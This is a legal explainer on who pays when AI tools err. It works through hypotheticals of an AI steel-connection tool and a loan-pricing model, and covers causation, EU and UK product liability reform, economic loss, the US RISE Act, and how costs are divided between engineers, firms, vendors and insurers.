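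The other exception comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Scientists could not tell which exposure was responsible. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer's breach to have materially increased the risk. It did not overrule *Wilsher*, where the five possible causes were of different kinds rather than repeated exposures to the same substance.

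*Fairchild* is of limited use for AI errors. A&O Shearman points out that courts have not applied it outside personal injury, though the taskforce notes that some people think they should. The injured worker could therefore try to rely on it, but the lender would be asking the court to extend the law. The possible causes of the tool's error also look more like the mix of different causes in *Wilsher*. And opacity is not quite the same as scientific impossibility, because an expert can rerun a model if somebody has kept it, which can't be done with a cancer.

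Matthew Lavy, who led the taskforce's drafters, told the Law Gazette that the liability gap over causation is more theoretical than real, though courts might have to decide cases before this is certain. CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm* (2026) reports that the Law Society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery, wants it to be easier to prove what caused AI harm. Lavy is probably right about claims against professionals, since these rarely require looking inside the model, but Jeffery's concern is stronger for claims against developers.

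### Can the accident itself be evidence?

US courts sometimes let a jury infer negligence from the accident, a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In the classic case, which was English, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Barrels do not normally do that unless someone has been careless. AI Standard of Care's *Res ipsa loquitur AI*, a page on an anonymous website, lists three requirements:

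- The event would not normally happen without negligence.
- The defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm.
- The claimant did not contribute to it.

The website's description of the doctrine as a powerful solution for AI that nobody can explain seems too optimistic, at least for claims against vendors, because AI tools make mistakes even when their makers are careful. Suppose one vendor in ten is careless, and that careless vendors' tools undersize 2% of joints while careful vendors' tools undersize 1%. If ten vendors' tools each sized 1,000 joints, the careless vendor's tool would make 20 errors and the other nine would make 90 in total. An error would then have only about an 18% chance of coming from the careless vendor's tool.

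The inference of carelessness is stronger against the engineer. Suppose one engineer in ten is careless and lets a bad joint through in one schedule in 20, while careful engineers do so in one in 1,000. About 85% of the bad schedules would then come from careless engineers. These figures are invented, but the contrast is realistic because the engineer's job was to catch the tool's mistakes. A claimant would still usually need to call an engineer to explain this to the jury. That engineer could also say which check was missing, so the claimant would hardly need the doctrine.

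The requirement of exclusive control is another obstacle, because the engineer writes the prompt, the vendor runs the tool, and another company may have built the underlying model. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), California's Supreme Court relaxed this requirement for a patient who woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and called on the whole medical team to explain the injury. Someone harmed by an AI error could ask for similar treatment. But the medical team could say what had happened while the patient was unconscious, whereas an AI company may not know what caused the error.

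### Disclosure and presumptions in EU product claims

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes it easier to prove that a product was defective, and it covers software placed on the market after December 8, 2026. It applies to claims against manufacturers and some suppliers, so in the steel example it could help the worker's claim against the vendor.

Under Article 9, the worker must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The sealed schedule, the bolt calculation and proof that the engineer used the tool might be enough. The court must then require the vendor to disclose relevant evidence it holds, which could include test results, reports of similar errors and records of updates. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also order the vendor to present the evidence in an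 understandable form, rather than as a mass of raw logs. A vendor that needs evidence for its defence can ask for disclosure from the worker.

Article 10 starts from the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It then lists situations in which the court presumes part of this:

| What has been shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
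| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

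A tool that specified no bolts would be obviously malfunctioning, but one that specified three instead of four probably would not be, because three looks reasonable. The worker would therefore depend on the last row of the table, which is meant for technically or scientifically complex cases. An expert could run the tool on 1,000 ordinary joints and show that it undersizes far more of them than competing tools do. This would be good evidence that the tool is likely to be defective, even if nobody can find the fault inside it.

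The worker still has to prove the injury and show that a defect is likely. Needing to show only likelihood is a real advantage in countries where courts normally demand near certainty, but it may make little difference in Ireland, where a claimant already wins by showing that something is more likely than not.

The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a log showing that the tool specified four bolts and the engineer changed the number, or with evidence that the joint failed because the fabricator used weak steel. Arguing that nobody can know why the model specified three would be unlikely to succeed, because that difficulty is the reason for the presumption.

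### What the withdrawn directive would have added

The Product Liability Directive covers defective products but does not cover claims that a person was careless. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims for any type of damage and any victim, including businesses with purely financial losses.

Under the text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, the claimant would still have had to prove that the AI's output led to the damage. But the court would have presumed that the defendant's fault led to the output if the defendant had breached a legal duty directly intended to prevent that damage and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output. For example, if a vendor had broken a legal requirement on the quality of its training data and its tool then produced a dangerous design, the victim would not have had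 to trace the bad data through the model.

Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose or preserve evidence about high-risk AI systems, even before the victim sued. If a defendant disobeyed such an order during a claim, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty. For systems not classed as high-risk, the presumption of causation would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. Defendants could have rebutted all these presumptions.

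The proposal would have done little to help the worker's claim against the engineer. That claim is that the engineer failed to check the schedule after the tool produced it, and this failure came too late to have influenced the tool's output. The presumption would have been more useful against the vendor, or against an engineer who had given the tool the wrong loads.

In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI liability directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). A European Parliament committee had called the directive premature and unnecessary, and the withdrawal became official in October 2025 (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). The separate rules of the 27 member states therefore still govern claims based on fault.

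### Why records decide cases

Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that the reasoning between an AI's input and its output may not be recoverable. The law firm advises lawyers to find out early whether audit logs, metadata and test documents exist and how to preserve them.

The prompt and input files show whether the engineer gave the tool the right loads. An expert needs the model version to know which system to test. The saved output shows whether the tool specified three bolts or somebody mistyped a four. None of these records proves that the engineer checked the schedule. The best evidence of that is the engineer's own calculations, dated before the seal.

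Repeating the prompt is a poor substitute for a saved output. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may give four bolts today and three tomorrow, and the vendor may have replaced the model since. If a tool makes a certain mistake once in 100 runs, an expert who repeats the prompt 50 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it. The expert would need 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even if the mistake appears, this shows only that the tool can make it, not that it did so on the day in question.

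Missing records normally hurt the claimant, who has to prove the case. English courts make an exception if the defendant's own breach of duty created the difficulty. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a ship's worker had lost hearing, and the employer had never measured the noise on board, as it should have. The Court of Appeal held that judges should then view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. Mandagere reports that the taskforce would extend this to a developer who should have recorded a system's inputs, or a professional who should have written down why an output was reliable. An engineer who claims to have checked every joint but has no calculations to support that claim could therefore have trouble persuading a judge.

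The EU's product rules require the vendor to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a vendor that never kept logs may have nothing to disclose and may avoid the presumption that follows from withholding evidence. The worker could still argue that proof was excessively difficult. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a judge to tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive the other side of them, so carelessness is not enough.

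None of these rules helps a claimant who failed to keep records it should have kept. If the lender's own staff ran the loan-pricing model, overwrote it every month and didn't save the old versions or the applications it scored, the lender can't run the experiment with the collections calls. The firm that built the model can keep blaming the economy, and the lender may be unable to prove otherwise.

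## Who can be sued for physical harm, and who for financial loss?

The injured worker can sue many more people than the lender can, even if both can prove that a careless mistake cost them money. Courts expect almost everyone to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. They are much less willing to make someone pay for carelessly causing only financial loss, unless that person had a contract with the claimant or gave advice that the claimant was meant to rely on.

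### Why purely financial loss is harder to recover

In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), workmen digging up an English road carelessly cut the power cable to a metal factory. The factory had to stop a melt partway through, which reduced the value of the metal by £368 and cost the factory £400 in profit on that batch. It also lost £1,767 in profit on four batches it could not start while the power was off. Although the same careless act caused all three losses, the Court of Appeal awarded only the first two. The £1,767 was pure economic loss because it did not follow from damage to any of the factory's property.

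The usual reason for the rule comes from the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who warned in *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 case about auditors, against "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A weak joint can injure only the people near it, but an error in the loan-pricing model could lose money for the lender, the investors who bought its loans, and a rival that copied its prices. Businesses can also use contracts to protect themselves against financial loss, while a passer-by has no such way to guard against a falling beam.

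One objection to this reasoning is that losing one's savings can be worse than breaking a wrist. But AI makes Cardozo's worry more realistic, because one error in a model used by 300 lenders could harm all of them in the same month.

The rule doesn't affect the worker's lost wages, because those follow from an injury.

### The exception for negligent advice

English courts have allowed some claims for pure economic loss since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank gave a favourable reference. The client then failed, and the agency lost more than £17,000. The House of Lords held that someone who accepts responsibility for advice can owe a duty of care to a person who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract. The agency still lost its case, because the bank had said it gave the reference "without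 responsibility".

*Caparo v Dickman* (1990) limits who can use this exception. Caparo bought shares in a company and then took it over, relying on audited accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million. Caparo alleged that the company had actually lost more than £400,000. The Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, because the audit was meant to help existing shareholders supervise the company, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. An adviser normally owes a duty only if they know that the advice will reach the claimant, or a small group that includes the claimant, for a particular kind of transaction, and that the claimant will probably rely on it.

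Many US courts follow a similar rule in section 552 of the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law. It applies to people who, in the course of their business, carelessly supply false information to guide others in business transactions. They are liable only to the limited group they meant to guide, or knew that their client meant to guide, and only for the transaction they had in mind or one much like it. The claimant must also have had good reason to rely on the information.

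Suppose a consulting firm signs a report saying a lender's loan-pricing model is sound. The firm knows the lender will show the report to a bank considering buying $50 million of its loans. The bank can probably sue if the firm was careless in preparing the report. A hedge fund that finds the report online two years later and buys some of the loans probably cannot.

Neither test requires the firm to explain how the AI works, but it matters a great deal whether the firm signs the report. According to Slaughter and May, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks that someone who merely passes on information as AI-generated, without any knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. A firm that signs the report as its own opinion cannot easily make that argument.

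### Claims by the injured worker

The worker can sue the engineer even without a contract between them. The engineer owes a duty of care to people in the building because a careless design can foreseeably injure them. The engineer's firm may also be vicariously liable.

In the US, an injured worker usually cannot sue their own employer for negligence, because workers' compensation normally replaces that claim. It pays without proof of fault, but often less than a court would award, so the worker has a strong reason to sue outsiders such as the engineer and the AI vendor.

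English employers have a non-delegable duty to provide a safe system of work. Mishcon de Reya reports that the taskforce expects an employer to be liable if AI causes harm that this duty was meant to prevent, even if the employer was not negligent in allowing its use. That would help a worker injured because their employer used an AI tool to plan how to lift the beams, but it is less likely to help one injured because an outside engineer's tool undersized a joint.

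A negligence claim against an AI developer depends partly on what the developer made. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks the developer of a narrow application may owe a duty of care to people the application could harm. Its example is a tool that helps radiologists read scans. The developer may owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make errors, that radiologists would have trouble detecting them, and that the errors would cause harm.

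A vendor of connection-design software should know that its tool makes errors and that a weak joint can kill someone. But if the tool specifies three bolts where four are needed, a competent engineer can find the error with a short calculation, so the vendor could argue that it reasonably expected the engineer to catch it. The worker's claim would be stronger if the tool had made an error that ordinary checks would miss, such as sending the wrong file to the fabricator's machines.

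The maker of a general-purpose model is less likely to owe the worker a duty. People use these models for so many things that it may be hard to show the maker could have foreseen a particular use, and the taskforce thinks a duty is unlikely for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. If the engineer sized the connections with an ordinary chatbot, the worker would have a weak claim against the chatbot's maker but a stronger one against the engineer for choosing it. The claim against the maker could be stronger if it had promoted the model for structural design, because that use would then be easy to foresee.

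The taskforce also distinguishes mistakes from deliberate misuse. It thinks developers will rarely have to pay when a bad actor misuses their AI, unless the AI was plainly dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as saying that "the more general purpose the AI", the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable. An engineer who trusts a tool too much is not a bad actor, so the worker does not have to meet the stricter test for misuse.

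The taskforce thinks that application developers who have previously sent out updates to deal with risks may have accepted responsibility, which would make them more likely to owe a duty. It relies partly on *Tulip Trading* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that the developers who controlled some cryptocurrency software owed duties to the currency's owners. A&O Shearman accepts that this could discourage developers from sending out updates, but doubts that it will matter much, because failing to send one out could itself be negligent and would make an accident more likely.

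### Claims by the building's owner

English law would probably treat most of the owner's $2 million bill for repairs and delay as pure economic loss, even though the broken steel makes it look like property damage.

*Murphy v Brentwood District Council* (1990) is the main authority on the distinction between physical harm and financial loss. The council had approved the foundations of a house after consulting engineers who failed to notice errors in the calculations. The foundations cracked, and the owner sold the house for £35,000 less than it would otherwise have been worth. The House of Lords held that he could not recover this loss from the council in negligence, because the house was already defective when he bought it and its lower value was a financial loss. Damage to his other property, such as a car crushed by a falling beam, would have been property damage.

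So the steel building's owner needs a contract, or something close to one, to sue for financial loss. If the owner hired the engineer's firm, the firm usually owes the owner a duty of care as well as its duties under the contract. If the owner hired a contractor who then hired the engineer, the owner would normally claim against the contractor. Someone who buys the building five years later may have no claim unless the engineer's firm gave a separate written promise that covers later owners.

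Homes have more protection in England. The Defective Premises Act 1972 requires people who work on a new home to do the work properly, so that the home is fit to live in. In *URS v BDW* (2025), a developer had paid to repair apartment blocks after finding serious faults in the structural design. The UK Supreme Court let the developer sue its engineers for negligence and under the Act, even though it had already sold the blocks.

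US states disagree about whether people can sue a design professional for financial loss when they have no contract with that professional. In *Bilt-Rite v. The Architectural Studio* (2005), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court used section 552 to let a contractor sue an architect over plans that made the job cost more than the contractor expected. Ohio's Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim in *Floor Craft v. Parma Community General Hospital* (1990). If an AI tool's bad drawings cost a contractor money, whether the contractor can sue could depend on which state the building is in.

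The owner will usually have no contract with the AI vendor either. In England a negligence claim against the vendor would meet the same objection as in *Murphy*, and the owner could hardly claim to have relied on the vendor's advice if it had never heard of the tool. The owner will probably sue the engineer's firm, which can then try to recover some of the money from the vendor.

### Claims by the lender

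If the analyst who signed off on the model is an employee, the lender can dismiss the analyst but will probably have to bear the loss itself, because few analysts could pay $1.2 million.

If the analyst works for an outside firm, the lender can sue the firm in contract and usually for negligent advice as well. It can recover only the kind of loss the advice was meant to prevent. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), an auditor had wrongly told a mortgage lender it could use a special accounting treatment for certain interest-rate contracts. When the mistake was discovered, the lender had to end the contracts early at great cost. The UK Supreme Court held the auditor liable because the advice was meant to protect the lender from this risk. The lender recovered only half its loss because it had also been careless.

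By the same reasoning, a firm hired to test whether the model predicts defaults accurately could owe the lender for losses caused by the model's bad predictions, but would not owe for losses the lender suffered because it had borrowed too much.

The lender's own behaviour could reduce the award, as happened in the Grant Thornton case. According to Pinsent Masons, one of the taskforce's examples of contributory negligence is a user who fails to intervene when errors first emerge. If the model had predicted 20 defaults in the first 1,000 loans and the lender saw 40 but kept using the model, the lender would have trouble recovering all its losses on the next 9,000.

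The lender may have no claim against the AI vendor except under their contract, which probably caps what the vendor must pay. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce thinks the developer of a model or application is unlikely to be "making a statement" to users each time the system produces an answer. That would defeat most claims for negligent advice based on the answers. The vendor is still responsible for what it says about the product. If its brochure falsely says it tested the model on two million loans, the lender can base a claim on that.

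A company that uses a chatbot to deal with customers is more exposed to liability than the one that built it. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about C$650 for negligent misrepresentation. So if a lender's chatbot misleads a borrower about interest rates, the borrower has a fairly good claim against the lender, even though the loss is purely financial.

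### Is AI software a product in England?

If the tool counts as a product, the worker could use product liability and would not have to prove that the vendor was careless. In England and Wales, a connection-design tool that engineers use over the internet probably does not count. The taskforce thinks the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a driverless car.

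The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) calls the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. One problem is that it is unclear whether downloaded software counts as a product. Another is the test for a defect, which is whether the product is as safe as people are generally entitled to expect. That level of safety is hard to define for a tool that sometimes designs faulty joints and that even its developers do not fully understand.

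On October 8, 2026, the Law Commission opened a consultation that runs until January 14, 2027. Its provisional proposals, set out on its *Product liability* page, would treat software and AI systems as products however a supplier delivers them. The proposals would also let courts presume a defect when proving one is exceptionally difficult, and let people claim for lost data and for damage to property they use for both private and professional purposes.

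Claimants currently cannot sue more than ten years after a product is supplied. The Commission also proposes extending this limit to 25 years for harm that stays hidden. That could matter for buildings, because a weak joint might hold for 15 years before failing under unusually heavy snow.

None of the main proposals would let the lender claim for pure economic loss. The final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would still have to act on it, so the 1987 Act will probably govern English claims for several more years.

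### The new EU rules

The EU's Directive 2024/2853, whose presumptions ease the burden of proof, states that software is a product, including AI. But only people can claim under it, not companies, and only for these kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
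- loss or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes

The injured worker can therefore sue the vendor under the Directive, even though the tool was for professionals. The lender and the company that owns the building cannot sue under it.

The maker of a general-purpose model could also be liable. The Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the product's manufacturer built the component in and it made the product defective. If the connection tool runs on another company's language model and a defect in that model caused the error, the worker could sue both companies. The worker would not have to show that the model's maker could foresee its use in structural design, which is the main difficulty in suing the maker under English negligence law.

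The vendor's one promising argument is that "three bolts" is just information, which the Directive's introductory text says is not a product. In *KRONE* (C-65/20, 2021), a case under the old rules, a reader suffered a skin reaction after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The worker would answer that the newspaper printed someone's advice, whereas the tool calculated the number itself, and that calculating connections is the product's purpose. The worker's argument seems better, because otherwise the Directive would hardly apply to software that gives its users answers. No court has yet decided the question under the new rules.

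The Directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to turn it into national law. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only about a third of them had published draft bills by June, so some will probably be late. A directive does not by itself bind private companies, so in a country that misses the deadline, the worker might have to sue the vendor under the old national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can. Northern Ireland is also due to adopt the new rules by December 9, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*, so the law there could soon differ from the law in the rest of the UK.

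A tool released in 2025 stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it later. Vendors update AI tools so often that parties will probably dispute whether a new model or a large update made an old tool a new product.

### A divided US case law

US law has no general rule on whether software is a product. Mindy Duffourc, a law professor at Maastricht University, found that the same online gambling app counted as a product in one state but not in another, according to Legal Theory Blog's summary of the article, *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026).

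The best-known AI ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that its software was not a tangible product, but in May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the strict liability claim. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, the court treated the app as a product where the alleged defect arose from its design, but not where it arose from the ideas or expressions in it.

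Lawyers disagree about how much this ruling decided. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that whether the chatbot was a product "remained open". They probably disagree because the court had to decide only whether the claim could go ahead if the mother's allegations were true. The parties settled before there was a final answer.

AI companies still dispute that product liability law applies to chatbots. In a group of California cases about ChatGPT, OpenAI describes it as a "software based service", according to the National Law Review. In a separate case over a suicide, Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

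The distinction in *Garcia* would help the worker, because the number of bolts in a joint is not an idea or opinion in any ordinary sense. The worker could also point to a specific design choice, such as the vendor's failure to have the tool check each answer against the design code before showing it. The vendor would reply that it sells a service over the internet and that the engineer, not the worker, received it.

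Even if the tool is a product, a court has to decide what counts as a defect. A ladder with a cracked rung is always defective, but an AI tool might specify four bolts for a joint one day and three the next. Duffourc proposes a new category, "risk management defects", for products that behave this way. Judging a product by how well its maker managed the risks could make the claim quite similar to one for negligence, which would remove some of the advantage of suing without having to prove fault.

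Product liability rarely covers pure economic loss in the US either. The building's owner might avoid this by arguing that the tool was the product and the building was other property it damaged. The vendor could answer that the owner had bought a building with a bad part in it. Florida's Supreme Court similarly held in *Casa Clara* (1993) that homeowners could not sue the supplier of defective concrete in tort, because the product they had bought was the whole home.

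If the tool was defective and caused the loss, each claimant's position against the vendor in product liability would look roughly like this:

| Claimant | England and Wales | EU, under the new Directive | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured worker | Only if the AI is part of a physical product | Yes | If the court treats the tool as a product |
| Company that owns the building | No | No | Possibly, for damage to the building |
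| Family whose own house is damaged | Only if the AI is part of a physical product | Probably | Possibly |
| Lender | No | No | Very unlikely |

### Can a developer say that users should have checked?

Developers usually warn that AI makes mistakes and that users should check its answers. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich rejected a version of this defence in a case against Google.

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above ordinary search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes a case in which one of them wrongly said that a publishing house ran subscription scams under changing names. A Munich court granted an interim injunction that prohibits Google from repeating the false claims about two publishers, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds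 in Munich*.

For about two decades, German courts had held search engines liable for other people's content only after someone had notified them of an obvious violation. The Munich court instead treated the overviews as Google's own content. It rejected the arguments that users could check the answers themselves and that they generally know not to trust AI blindly. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) welcomes the ruling. He argues that a company would be liable if it had hired people to write the summaries, and that excusing it when it uses AI would reward it for replacing them.

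The ruling is not final, and Google has said it will appeal, according to Security Management. It also concerns false statements about a business under German law, not bad engineering or financial advice.

Still, the court's reasoning is relevant to the worker's claim. The publishers had not asked Google's AI anything, so a warning to check its answers could not protect them. The worker, who never saw the connection schedule, is in the same position. A vendor has a much stronger argument that the engineer and the lender should have checked the output, because they chose to use the tool, could read the warnings, and had a duty, or at least a good reason, to check.

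This may also explain an apparent conflict with the UK taskforce, which thinks a provider may be less responsible for a chatbot's statements if it labels them as AI-generated and unreviewed. The taskforce was discussing people who relied on the statements. A label can warn those people, but it does little to protect someone the statements are about.

### The RISE Act

A US Senate bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (S. 2081), would make many AI developers immune from civil liability for errors their AI makes when a "learned professional" uses it to provide services to a client. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the bill in June 2025.

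To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both up to date. The model card describes the AI's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape how the AI behaves, including any hidden system prompt and the guidance given to the people who rated its answers during training. The developer could black out trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to give written reasons. It would also have to clearly tell professionals the AI's known limitations, how it can fail and what work it suits.

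The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after deploying a new version or discovering a material new way the AI can fail. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its immunity only for later harm that resulted from the missing update. The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. Where the immunity applied, it would override state law.

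According to a press release from Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), AI developers face differing state rules and can be liable even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. The office argues that this discourages investment. It says professionals, including engineers and financial advisers, would remain responsible for checking the output and would have better information about what the AI can and cannot do.

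The information could be valuable. In the Mortenson case, Timberline knew about the bug in its bidding software weeks before the contractor ordered the software. The bill would not have covered a contractor preparing its own bid, but a vendor that did not disclose a similar fault in an engineering tool could lose its immunity after 30 days. The documents would help the engineer decide what to check, but they would not explain why the tool chose three bolts for a particular joint, and the engineer would still have to do the checking.

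The developer's immunity is not limited to claims by the professional's client, so it appears to block the injured worker's claim too. If the engineer and the firm could not pay in full, the worker could not recover the rest from the developer, even if the developer had been negligent.

The bill could also weaken the incentive to fix errors. Suppose a vendor learns that its tool undersizes one in 100 joints of an unusual shape. It could spend $5 million on the problem or add a one-sentence warning to its documentation. The warning might be enough to keep its immunity, unless a court thought that selling the tool with a known fault was reckless. Engineers might stop buying the tool, but only if they read the warning and had a better alternative.

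The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made a broader version of this objection, though not about the bill, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026). It found that large AI developers already have far too much freedom to pass liability on to those who deploy their systems, who are often less able to identify risks. It argued that responsibility should sit with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. That is arguably the engineer for an ordinary bolted joint, where a short calculation can catch the error, but almost certainly the developer for a fault that appears only once in thousands of runs.

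The definitions would also cause disputes. A learned professional must have a licence, certificate or other official authorisation, and must exercise "independent professional judgment when using tools". The analyst who signed off on the loan-pricing model probably has no licence for that work, and an analyst employed by the lender has no outside client, so the bill might not protect the vendor in that case. An engineer who sealed the steel schedule after a glance arguably exercised no judgment. The worker could then argue that the immunity does not apply, so the vendor's protection would depend on how carefully its customer had checked the work.

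The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day Lummis introduced it, and it appears to have gone no further. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Bills that would widen developers' liability

Other senators want developers to face more claims. Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, but it has not become law either. It would classify AI systems as products, settling the question the court in *Garcia* left partly open, and create a federal product liability claim against their developers. The injured worker would then have a claim against the vendor in every state.

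In autumn 2026 a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI when someone misuses it, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The senators were mainly concerned with cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. A rule aimed at misuse would do little for someone hurt by an honest mistake in a steel schedule, but the proposal suggests that support for shielding developers from liability has weakened since Lummis introduced the RISE Act.

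## How is the cost divided between the professional, the firm, the vendor and the insurer?

The party that pays the claimant often doesn't bear the whole loss. After the connection fails, the engineer's firm may have to pay for the engineer's mistake, and may then recover some of the money from the AI vendor and claim the rest from its insurer. The division depends largely on contracts the parties signed before anyone designed the connection.

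### The firm's liability for its engineer

If the engineer carelessly sealed the schedule, the firm is vicariously liable because sealing it was part of the engineer's job. This is probably true even if the firm had banned the tool. Courts have generally held that employees who do their job in a forbidden way are still acting within it, so a firm can be liable for an employee who secretly sizes connections with a chatbot. Several people interviewed for ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) thought engineering firms often underestimate how much their employees already use AI.

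The firm is not vicariously liable for the AI tool because, as Mishcon de Reya explains, vicarious liability can arise only for the wrongs of another legal person.

This could leave a claimant worse off than if a human had done the work. If a junior engineer carelessly undersizes a joint and a senior engineer misses the error despite reviewing the work with reasonable care, the firm is liable for the junior engineer's carelessness. If an AI tool makes the same mistake and the senior engineer misses it despite an equally careful review, no employee has been careless. The claimant would then have to sue the vendor or show that the firm was careless in some other way, such as in choosing the tool.

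A non-delegable duty can close this gap. Mills & Reeve reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce discussed such duties in its final Legal Statement but not in its draft. According to Clyde & Co, paragraph 36 concerns NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England. A trust that uses an AI diagnostic tool still owes its patients a non-delegable duty of care, so it probably cannot escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective.

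The worker and the building's owner would struggle to use this argument against an engineering firm in England. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court mostly limited non-delegable duties to cases involving especially dependent people, such as patients and schoolchildren, or unusually hazardous work. Missouri's court was stricter in the Hyatt case, holding that an engineer's seal created a non-delegable duty, but that case was about discipline, not compensation.

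### When the engineer is personally liable

In the US, engineers who work for a company can normally still be sued for their own negligence, so the injured worker could sue both the engineer and the firm. Florida allows a firm's contract with its client to protect individual engineers, but only from claims for financial loss. The contract must also state this protection in capital letters at least five point sizes larger than the rest of the text.

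English courts are more reluctant to make employees pay for financial loss, but they sometimes do. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), an employed surveyor had signed a careless valuation of a house. His employer went bankrupt and had no insurance for the claim, and the Court of Appeal held the surveyor personally liable to the buyer. An employed engineer is also most exposed when the firm is bankrupt and uninsured, because a claimant who can collect from the firm or its insurer has little reason to sue the employee.

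A firm that has paid for an employee's mistake may be able to claim the money back from the employee. The House of Lords allowed this in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), after a lorry driver reversed into his father. The driver's employer was liable, and its insurer paid the father and then recovered the money from the driver. The decision was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to make such claims unless the employee had colluded or acted deliberately. Engineering firms' policies also usually cover their employees, so an insurer is even less likely to claim against an engineer.

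### What the firm can recover from the vendor

When two parties are liable for the same harm, the one that pays can claim a contribution from the other. In England, courts set a "just and equitable" share under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, based on each party's responsibility for the damage. Mills & Reeve reports the taskforce's view that a party liable under a non-delegable duty can claim under the Act against whoever was at fault, such as the AI developer.

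But the Act applies only if the developer is also liable to the person who suffered the loss, and in England that is doubtful when the loss is the owner's repair bill. The firm might instead have to sue the vendor for breaching the software licence, and vendors write those licences to protect themselves.

In 2025, OpenAI's terms for individual users capped its liability at $100 or the user's last 12 months of fees, whichever was greater. An engineer who used a $20-a-month subscription to size connections could have recovered at most $240 from OpenAI. The terms also told users not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice. Autodesk, whose design software many engineers use, has long warned customers that its products do not replace their professional judgment. Terms like these predate AI, as Mortenson found when its bidding software failed.

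Some AI vendors also give business customers indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses. These usually cover claims of copyright infringement by the AI, but rarely claims over engineering errors. Clyde & Co advises hospitals to negotiate strong indemnities before buying AI tools, because recovering money from the developer may depend on them. A large engineering firm might be able to do the same, but a firm of five people will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

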